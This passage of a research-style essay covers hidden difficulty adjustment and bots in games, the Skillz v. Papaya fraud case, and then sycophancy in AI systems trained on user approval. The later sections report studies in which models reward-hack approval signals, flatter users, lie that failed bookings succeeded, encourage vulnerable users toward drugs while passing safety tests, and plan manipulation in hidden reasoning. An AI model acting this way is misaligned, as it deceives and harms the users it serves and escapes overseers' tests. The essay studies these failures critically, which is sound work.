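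An outside check would have been more convincing if others could repeat it. If the game favoured the side that was behind, that side should score more often on shots from similar positions by similar footballers. Anyone with enough match records could test this without seeing EA's code. The test wouldn't catch every form of scripting, but it would check for the sudden comeback, the form players complain about most easily.

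GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* notes that EA still faced class actions in the United States and Canada after the case ended. The plaintiffs in those suits argued that selling random packs broke gambling laws, a claim that didn't depend on hidden adjustment.

### Call of Duty's matchmaking

Players of *Call of Duty* argue about how strongly the game should match people by skill. Critics complain that close matching makes them "sweat" through every round of a game most people play casually, according to PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players*. They prefer random matches, in which they sometimes dominate and sometimes get destroyed. Close matching also hides improvement, because players who get better face better opponents and win about as often as before.

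Activision mostly stayed out of the argument over skill-based matchmaking until 2024, when it began publishing papers on its system. One revealed that the company had loosened skill matching for half of the North American players of *Modern Warfare III* without telling them. PC Gamer's writer called the paper "as impressive as it is jarring" and the company "sneaky devils", but he accepted the paper's conclusion that random matching mostly benefits very good players. He expected critics to skip the graphs and keep calling skill-based matchmaking trash.

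According to his headline, Activision had determined that players like skill-based matchmaking "even if they don't know it". But the test measured what players did, and someone might return less often under looser matching and still prefer it. The higher rate of quitting mid-match makes this less likely.

Publishing the evidence didn't end the complaints. In 2025, after the public test of *Black Ops 7*, its developer, Treyarch, made "minimal skill consideration" the default. PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years, Black Ops 7 will finally ditch* described this as the reversal of a trend that went back to *Call of Duty 4*. Treyarch also brought back persistent lobbies, which keep the same players together from one match to the next.

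Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) reports that the developer described skill as "minimally considered" in "Open" playlists and an "important consideration" in the single "Standard" playlist available at launch. Windows Central's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 WILL have open matchmaking at launch* discusses whether Activision acted for the good of the game or out of fear of losing players to *Battlefield 6*, and concludes that the motive doesn't matter.

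Labels gave players a choice but almost no way to check that the software worked as labeled. A player in the weakest tenth would need to record roughly forty matches to tell looser matching from tighter with reasonable confidence, based on Activision's figures for how often such players finish in the lower half of a team match. An average player could not tell the difference this way, no matter how many matches she recorded, because she finishes in the lower half about half the time under either system.

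In July 2026, Activision further reduced the role of skill in *Black Ops 7* matchmaking, as Mahmoud reported in *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking*. The series then moved back toward skill-based matchmaking. Fans were already pressing the developers of *Modern Warfare 4* about matchmaking before its public test in August. GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet* quotes the developers' reply, "We asked for feedback and you definitely gave it to us." That month, the team published figures showing more quitting and more "Not Fun" ratings in open matchmaking. The game's multiplayer mode launched in October without an open playlist, according to Highton's *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* (2026).

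GAMINGbible's *Call of Duty devs slap back at players* (2026) reports that players soon claimed the developers had "cranked" skill-based matchmaking. The playlist is missing and the use of skill-based matchmaking is well known, but players only suspect that the matching became stronger. Joe Cecot, the head of multiplayer, said of matchmaking, "I don't know if there's perfecting it."

The anger is also hard to measure, because people who are content with their matches have little reason to post about them. *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Chief Addresses Matchmaking Backlash* (Webb, 2026) cites early feedback that included "Worst Call of Duty ever" but attributes it to a vocal group. GAMINGbible's article about the complaints called the same game the best in the series for 15 years.

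### Skillz v. Papaya

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, runs apps such as Solitaire Cash and Bubble Cash, in which people pay to enter a tournament and the highest scorers win money. The American company Skillz created the first platform of this kind in 2012, and Papaya began competing with it in 2019. In March 2024, Skillz sued Papaya for false advertising.

Such a platform needs enough people of similar skill who want to play at the same moment, which the industry calls liquidity. Papaya used bots to make up for a shortage of players. Federal judge Denise Cote described two kinds in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (2025). Liquidity bots filled empty places so that tournaments would finish quickly and players could spend their winnings on another. Tailored bots gave a particular player a result that Papaya had chosen in advance.

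The bots were scores that Papaya's algorithms assigned without playing solitaire, and they had usernames and profiles to make them look like customers. Cote explained this in a July 2026 opinion that Tushnet quotes at length in *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*. In a tailored session, every opponent was a bot, so Papaya could decide where the player finished by placing the other scores above or below hers, however well she played.

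Papaya used bots to give a win to players on a losing streak, to keep them entering tournaments. Mondaq's *Undisclosed Use of Bots in Allegedly Skill-Based Game* summarizes Skillz's allegation that Papaya also made players lose after they had won too much. Skillz said in its original complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Mobile Gaming Company Sues Rival Over Alleged Bot Use* (2024), that Papaya let players "win just enough that they don't quit".

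This is close to what engagement-optimized matchmaking was designed to do. The difference is that EA's model relied on real opponents to lose to players who were about to leave, while Papaya could create fake opponents for that purpose.

Between 2021 and 2024, Papaya used tailored bots in more than 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of the total. It stopped using bots in late 2023, so their share before then must have been higher. According to Tushnet's extracts, about 11 million people played in this period. More than half of them entered at least one tournament designed to make them lose, and more than 7.3 million entered one designed to make them win.

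### How Papaya gained a stake in the result

Papaya told customers that it had "no vested interest" in who won. In court, it defended this claim by arguing that it earned less from sessions with bots, because bots pay no entry fee. Its experts added that the bots had increased the prize money human players received. Both points could be true even if the promise was false. Suppose, for example, that five entrants pay $5 each to compete for a $20 prize.

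| Entrants | Papaya's gain if a particular person loses | Papaya's gain if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | $5 | $5 |
| One person and four bots | $5 | –$15 |

When five people play, Papaya collects $25, pays out $20 and keeps $5 whoever wins. When one person plays against four bots, it collects only $5 and has to cover the other $15 of the prize itself if she wins. If she wins one time in five, as she would against equally skilled players, Papaya makes $1 on average instead of $5.

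But the company now profits when the player loses, and it controls whether she does. If it lets her win one time in ten, its average profit rises to $3 per tournament. It can also afford to guarantee her a win, at a cost of $15, if that persuades her to enter five more tournaments at those odds.

Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes but paid customers only about $2 billion, because bots had "won" so many of the prizes.

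### Two hundred denials

Between 2021 and 2023, customers asked Papaya whether they were playing against people. According to Cote, the company replied more than 200 times that it did not use bots. It closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicion. A co-founder told staff to close one of the accounts because the player "smells like trouble". Papaya also removed posts about bots from its Facebook group.

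When executives saw that suspicion was damaging trust, they made the bots look more human. An employee wrote that "the margin of their winnings should be smaller and less obvious to our players". A company witness later called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by an outside customer support firm. The executives declined to answer questions about the case, citing their constitutional right to remain silent.

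Papaya argued that it had no general duty to tell customers about bots. DWO's *Skillz v. Papaya* explains that Cote rejected this argument because Skillz had sued over false statements, not a failure to disclose. Papaya had called its games "fair" and "skill-based" and promised opponents of similar skill. Skillz's expert Andreas Groehn showed a description assembled from Papaya's own wording to 400 people who had played such games, and 60 percent took it to mean that every player was human. Only 45.8 percent thought so after watching one of Papaya's video advertisements.

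The distinction between making a false statement and staying silent limits how far the case applies to other games. The case doesn't make bots unlawful, and it would be hard to use against Naughty Dog over the boulder in *Crash Bandicoot*, because the studio never described the boulder's speed to players. It may even encourage companies to say as little as possible. Regulatory Oversight interprets the case more broadly, warning that companies face significant legal risk if they simulate competition with bots and don't disclose it. That is sensible advice for companies that charge entry fees, since they can hardly sell a paid contest without saying something about who is competing.

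### The award

In April 2026, a jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages and advised Judge Cote on how much of Papaya's profit came from the deception. In July, Cote refused to overturn the verdict and ordered Papaya to give up $719 million in profits, a remedy called disgorgement. Skillz can collect this sum or the damages, but not both. Legal fees of about $10 million brought the total to roughly $730 million. Cote rejected Skillz's requests to double the profits award or triple the damages.

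Papaya's deception is much better established than the $719 million estimate of its profit from it, which depends on a bold assumption. Skillz's expert Jim Bergman found that Skillz had spent 2.1 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying user at a similar stage of growth. To estimate how Papaya would have done without bots, he divided its yearly revenue growth by 2.1, so growth of 84 percent, for example, would become 40 percent. Papaya objected that its design, social media and loyalty programs could explain part of the difference. Cote left these doubts for the jury to weigh.

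Papaya also objected that Bergman had compared what happened with a world without bots, when he should have compared it with one in which Papaya kept the bots and advertised them truthfully. Cote replied that this world could not have existed, because payment companies and others would have refused to work with Papaya and customers wouldn't have wanted to play against bots. Telling players about an adjustment seldom spoiled its effect in the laboratory, but Papaya's business could not have started in the same way if it had told players about the bots.

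The case did little for players. Skillz receives the money because it sued as a competitor. Skillz also asked the court to make Papaya show every user a notice about the bots for six months, but Cote refused. She reasoned that many current users might never have seen the false advertising, since Papaya had stopped using bots more than two years earlier, and that the notice would have promoted Skillz. Someone who played in 2022 and has since left may never learn that Papaya decided the results of some of their tournaments.

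Papaya also brought counterclaims over Skillz's advertising about how it matches players and keeps bots out. Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya's Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025) reports that these failed because Papaya hadn't shown that the statements injured it, which doesn't establish that the statements were true.

Papaya said in July that it would appeal, according to CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute*. In August, it said that the American ruling contained significant errors and that the appeal could take several years, according to CTech's *Papaya creates $100 million safety net while appealing $719 million Skillz ruling*.

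Skillz is still trying to collect. Papaya has sought creditor protection in Israel, and in October a Delaware bankruptcy court barred it from moving money out of its American accounts, except for certain routine payments. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that the court found Papaya had transferred more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial without telling the New York court. On November 17, a Tel Aviv court considered a new repayment plan, which Skillz opposes. Shafir (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, writes that the judge put great weight on keeping Papaya in business and told Skillz to propose a concrete alternative.

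### Gambling rules

Papaya had another reason to hide its bots, because they might have made its tournaments count as gambling. In her 2025 opinion, Cote explained that customers on a platform for contests of skill play one another and start under the same conditions, and the platform is supposed to earn the same amount whoever wins. A gambling business has a stake in the result. Papaya had assured app stores and payment companies that its games probably fell outside federal and most state gambling laws, without mentioning the bots. Disclosing them could have exposed Papaya to gambling regulation and taxes, or made it lose access to those stores and companies.

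New York law, as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, defines gambling as staking something of value on a "contest of chance" or on a future event outside the person's control or influence. A contest of chance is one in which chance matters to a material degree, even if skill matters too. Skillz alleged that the bots added enough randomness, under Papaya's control, to overwhelm skill. The future-event part of the definition seems to fit tailored sessions better, since a result that Papaya had chosen wasn't random and the player couldn't affect it.

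The verdict against Papaya was for false advertising. Nobody had to decide whether Papaya ran an illegal gambling business, and Cote wrote only that regulators might have treated it as one. Perkins Coie overstates the verdict when it says that the jury credited the gambling theory.

Rules for licensed gambling machines address adaptive odds much more directly. Nevada's Regulation 14 has long required machines whose results depend on chance to select each outcome at random. The selection must not detectably depend on earlier outcomes, the amount wagered, or how the person plays. After selecting an outcome, the machine may not make a further decision that changes the result it shows. If it imitates a live game such as poker, each card must be as likely to appear as it would be with a real deck.

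Nevada also requires a minimum average payout, but these rules go further. Suppose one machine charges $1 a spin and pays $9 with a probability of 10 percent on every spin. A second charges and pays the same amounts, but its probability of paying is only 5 percent until the player has lost thirteen times in a row, when the next spin always pays. Over many spins, the first returns 90 cents for each dollar and the second about 88, so a rule about averages would treat them almost alike. But the second pays less to someone who plays a few spins and more to someone who continues after a long run of losses. It breaks the rule on random selection because its odds depend on earlier outcomes.

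Disclosure wouldn't fix the problem with such a machine. If the casino posted the rule, people would wait for a stranger to lose thirteen times and then try to take her seat.

By this standard, a gambling machine could not use most of the adjustments in video games. *XCOM 2*'s bonus after a miss depends on an earlier outcome, and EA's puzzle boards depended on how many times someone had tried a level. *Fire Emblem*'s displayed chances would fail any requirement to show players the real odds. None of these is a scandal in an ordinary game, where players don't stake money on each shot or round. Papaya applied the same idea to cash contests, tailoring wins and losses while its customers believed that skill decided who got the money.

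### What players objected to

Secrecy was only a small part of the *Call of Duty* dispute. Activision explained its system and published results, but people kept complaining because they wanted different opponents, which disclosure couldn't give them. The undisclosed test added a grievance to an argument that was already years old.

The suspicion in the FIFA dispute was more serious because money was involved. A player who thinks a computer opponent has cheated may be briefly annoyed, but the plaintiffs thought the cheating was meant to sell them something, and they couldn't see enough of the system to rule it out.

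Papaya combined a hidden adjustment with entry fees and an explicit promise, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the anger. In another survey, Groehn asked people what they would do if they learned that some opponents they had thought were human were bots. When asked about stopping, 66.8 percent said they probably would. DWO cites this figure as evidence that bots mattered to players, but 54.8 percent said they would probably stop if they had to wait an hour for their results. The difference attributable to the bots is therefore about 12 percentage points, or about 10 when he asked about continuing instead of stopping.

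Papaya objected that people were reacting to having been deceived rather than to the bots. That is a fair criticism of the survey, but an odd defence for a company accused of deceiving them. To separate the two reactions, Groehn would have needed another group who heard about the bots before they ever played. Some customers who complained about bots also asked Papaya to close their accounts, which is some evidence that the matter was serious to them.

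EA and Papaya both denied doing what players of FIFA and Solitaire Cash suspected. As far as anyone has shown, EA's denial was true. Players who doubted Papaya's denial were right but could not prove it from their own results. The proof came out because Skillz was losing customers to Papaya, could afford years of litigation, and had a legal right to demand its competitor's documents.

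## What happens when assistants are trained on user approval

Papaya programmed its software to make particular players win or lose. An AI assistant can learn to please its users without anyone planning it, because developers train it partly on signs of what users like. The training may make a model flatter people in general, so that on average it agrees with them too readily. The model may also learn to adapt to each user, which shows up only when different people get different answers to the same question. Showing that the model or the company conceals that adaptation would require separate evidence.

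### From ratings to a reward

To train an assistant on approval, a company first collects judgements from people, who compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single answer. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements as a score. It then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

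Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how it can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. The usual reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief, and that raters choose an answer agreeing with it over one correcting it 60 percent of the time. The agreeing answer then scores 0.405 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

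new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

Here β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. The table applies the rule to a model that agreed with the false belief 20 percent of the time before training.

| Strength of optimization (β) | Agreement if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time | Agreement if raters choose the correction 60% of the time |
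|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Optimization amplifies whatever bias the ratings contain, so it can make a model more flattering or more truthful, depending on which the ratings favor. It can only amplify behavior the model already shows, so in this idealized account, a model that never agreed with a user's false belief before training would not start to.

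The quality of the corrections also matters. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear and kind. Agreement still wins most of the comparisons, but corrections score slightly higher on average, so a small amount of optimization makes the model correct people more often.

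Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, and used the models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

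Whether raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. In two, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, the difference was 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made wrong claims about morals or relationships, it reached 23 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions. On the same kinds of claims, annotators from five countries, recruited for a dataset on diverse values, favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points.

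Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people rating answers to their own questions favour agreement more than outside raters do, because they believe the mistake in the question. They haven't tested this, and the datasets differ in other ways. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is riskier than training on paid annotators' judgements.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately with 39.9 percent of test messages on average, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on criteria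 favouring the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta tested the effect of user approval in a field experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama models on the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which they do for only about one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

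The researchers combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

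The 28 percent increase is a rise from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it only estimates how useful the replies were. Still, a 16 percent drop is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose by up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

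The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model with the larger reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

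The developers chose an approval signal that correlated with people coming back, but training on it taught the models to end conversations, which the developers hadn't intended. Everyone in a test group talked to the same model, so the experiment shows a general change of manner rather than adaptation to particular people.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a full release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward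 signal.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small field experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had used user ratings to help train the update and then to help judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval,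 so the field experiment was a poor safeguard against sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI pointed out that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. It also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a passage reproduced in a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

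OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed, and it didn't report retraining the model without the users' ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. Meta's experiment is better evidence about causes, because its three models differed only in the weight given to hearts. The GPT-4o case shows that a flattering model can get past a large company's tests and reach the public.

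### Learning whom to please

When users differ in what they approve of, training on approval can favour different answers for different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely, collected new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

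They wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations across 28 scenarios of four kinds. In one kind, a person in a therapy-like conversation is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approves when the assistant encourages them. In another, the assistant's booking tool fails, and the user, who can't see the failure, dislikes being told about it. The third kind involves people who are unsure whether to do something harmful, and the fourth involves people with strong political views.

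At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. This behaviour earned the best ratings, so the main surprise is how little safety training did to prevent it.

The researchers then made the therapy scenarios more realistic, so that as few as 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and appropriate advice to everyone else. It did the same in a version where the text didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

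If each user approves only of the kind of answer she wants, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 percent of users, one that encourages everyone pleases 2 percent, and one that tells the two groups apart and answers each accordingly pleases them all. The third model's gain of two percentage points over the first was enough for training to produce it.

Such a model is hard to detect with standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The one trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no worse on them than the original, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, the test scores improved but the harm in the therapy scenarios hardly fell. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often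 helped, but in the booking scenarios the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

No real people took part in these experiments, which is their main weakness. Williams and colleagues call some of their set-ups unrealistic, and the models were small, although harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Han and colleagues later ran an experiment with real users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but the results were broken down by type of conversation, not by type of person, so the experiment can't show whether training on real approval leads models to single out vulnerable people.

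### Memory and user profiles

Other researchers have tested finished models by giving them information about a user and checking whether their answers change. Many assistants now store such information, as past conversations or as a short profile based on them.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts, and readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

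| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

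These increases don't prove that the models adapted to each person. Sycophancy also rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro after conversations that had nothing to do with the user. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have increased sycophancy more than the facts in the profiles did.

A second test is clearer on this point. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from her conversations, so being nice to everyone can't explain the shift. The shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

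Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether information about a user makes models more agreeable, or whether any extra text has the same effect, using 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science lowered agreement slightly. The matching profile made every model more agreeable, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers wrote each message to elicit agreement with that particular user, so the figures measure susceptibility in a hard test, not how often assistants do this in daily use.

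A model can also adapt to what someone reveals in a single message. Without any user profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent of messages whose writers seemed open to it.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers scored how far answers drifted towards the user's preferences, with 100 meaning no drift. Adding a user profile lowered the score from 76 to 10 for GPT-5.4 and from 49 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8 percent of the answers switched sides.

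Wang and colleagues also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different sets of user information. They classed 57.8 percent as showing a general tendency and only 5.5 percent as depending on a specific profile. This result and the reversal test can both hold, though they seem to conflict, if the model generally tends to take the user's side and the profile only determines which side that is. The same general tendency would then produce different answers for users with different views.

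The studies disagree about which models are safest, partly because they measure different things. Claude 4.6 Opus's answers hardly changed when a profile pushed it towards endorsing a doubtful claim, and GPT 5.1 wasn't more lenient towards people who had behaved badly. Wang and colleagues measured any shift from a neutral answer towards the user's preferences, including some personalization that people may want. A model could be good at rejecting falsehoods and still present a disputed question from the user's point of view.

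Memory makes another kind of sycophancy possible, in which an assistant goes along with a user who claims to remember something that isn't in the assistant's records. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, tests for this.

### What stays hidden

Users can easily notice when a model brings up irrelevant personal details, as models often did in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they are much less likely to notice what an answer leaves out. To measure these omissions, the researchers asked models for advice on 100 questions on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled the options the models suggested across all 50 people and marked which ones would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87 percent of the useful options without a profile of the person and 34 percent with one. The chance of leaving out a useful option varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical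 health.

A shorter list can be easier to use, but a person who sees only her own list can't know that the assistant would have told someone else about another option. This is covert adaptation even if the company discloses that its assistant has a memory and nobody intends to hide anything from her, because she isn't told how the memory changed her answer.

The evidence for deliberate concealment comes from Williams and colleagues, who let a model trained on the therapy scenarios reason privately before replying. With vulnerable users, its reasoning often included plans to manipulate or deceive them, nearly always with the excuse that this was for their own good. It left these plans out of its replies. When the researchers confronted the model about treating people differently, it tended either to admit it or to refuse to continue. These findings show that training on approval can produce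 a model that treats vulnerable users differently without telling them, though they don't establish an intention to deceive, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

No company is known to have done anything comparable. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. But the update wasn't aimed at particular users, and OpenAI described the flattery as unintended. The evidence is strong for a general tendency toward flattery and good for adaptation to the individual, at least in controlled tests. The only evidence of deliberate concealment from chosen users comes from one set of simulations.

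### Training against sycophancy

If training on user approval rewards agreement, a developer can add another reward to counteract this. OpenAI did so after the GPT-4o episode by scoring answers for sycophancy during training and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early field experiments, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

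This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but the company had trained the model on a similar score. Outside tests of its successors were less favorable. GPT-5.1 found no fault with the user in 41 percent of the conflicts that Jain and colleagues presented without context, and GPT-5.4 shifted strongly towards the preferences in a profile.

Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with raters who choose agreement 60 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the advantage the ratings gave to agreement. The model then still agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time, as it did before training. The method needs software that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a model under training may learn to exploit the software's mistakes. The researchers proved that their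 penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it.

A developer can also train a model against sycophancy and still release one that is more sycophantic than its predecessor. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and suggests nitrogen when the answer is hydrogen. Grok 4 went along with such suggestions 7 percent of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so 19 percent of the time with reasoning and 23 percent without. The card nevertheless says that training reduced sycophancy, which can be true if xAI compared Grok 4.1 with an earlier stage of its own training rather than with Grok 4.

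Grok 4.1 also took the top places on a test of emotional intelligence, and The Decoder suggested that its greater empathy might have come with more flattery. One model isn't enough to establish that connection, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, found in experiments that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Correcting sycophancy can go too far. Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, have become slightly more common. A reward that penalizes all agreement would push a model toward such responses, since users are often right.

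Personalization has proved harder to correct than open flattery. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether a question required the profile and memory before answering it. This removed most of the irrelevant personal details, but GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting the user's preferences rose only from 20 to 48, compared with nearly 100 when it had no information about the user. The share of useful options it mentioned rose from 39 to 45 percent, compared with 87 percent without that information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a memory system might leave out the profile entirely when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. The system would have to recognize such questions before the model sees the profile.

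## Experiments on confidence, judgement and skill

Whether a flattering answer or an easier level harms a person depends on what she believes and can do afterwards, and her ratings don't measure either. Some researchers have therefore compared people's views of themselves with an outside standard, such as their results without help.

### Betting on the next attempt

Constant and Levieux (2019), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence*, measured confidence by having players bet on their own success, because players who are asked how confident they feel may give a modest or boastful answer. The researchers built three games, which tested logic, dexterity and perception, and set the difficulty either at random or with a DDA system.

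The player looks at a challenge, stakes between one and seven points on beating it, and then tries. A win adds the stake to her score and a loss subtracts it. The researchers convert her bet, b, into an estimate of her chances:

estimated chance of success = (b − 1) / 6

A bet of 1 counts as a player estimating her chance of winning at 0 percent, and a bet of 7 as 100 percent. The researchers compare this estimate with her actual chance, which they calculate from many players' wins and losses, allowing for the difficulty of the challenge and her skill. If she bets 5, her estimate is 67 percent. If her actual chance is 50 percent, she is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

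The experiment showed that DDA can make players highly overconfident. Constant and Levieux expected this and suggest that the extra confidence may partly explain why adjustment improves a game.

DDA could have this effect because, like close matchmaking, it can hide a player's skill from her. If the game gets one step harder after each win and one step easier after each loss, she wins about half the time, however good she is. She could judge her skill from the difficulty level, but only if she could see it, as she can on *God Hand*'s gauge.

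The bets are an imperfect measure. If p is the player's chance of success, a bet changes her score on average by

b × (2p − 1)

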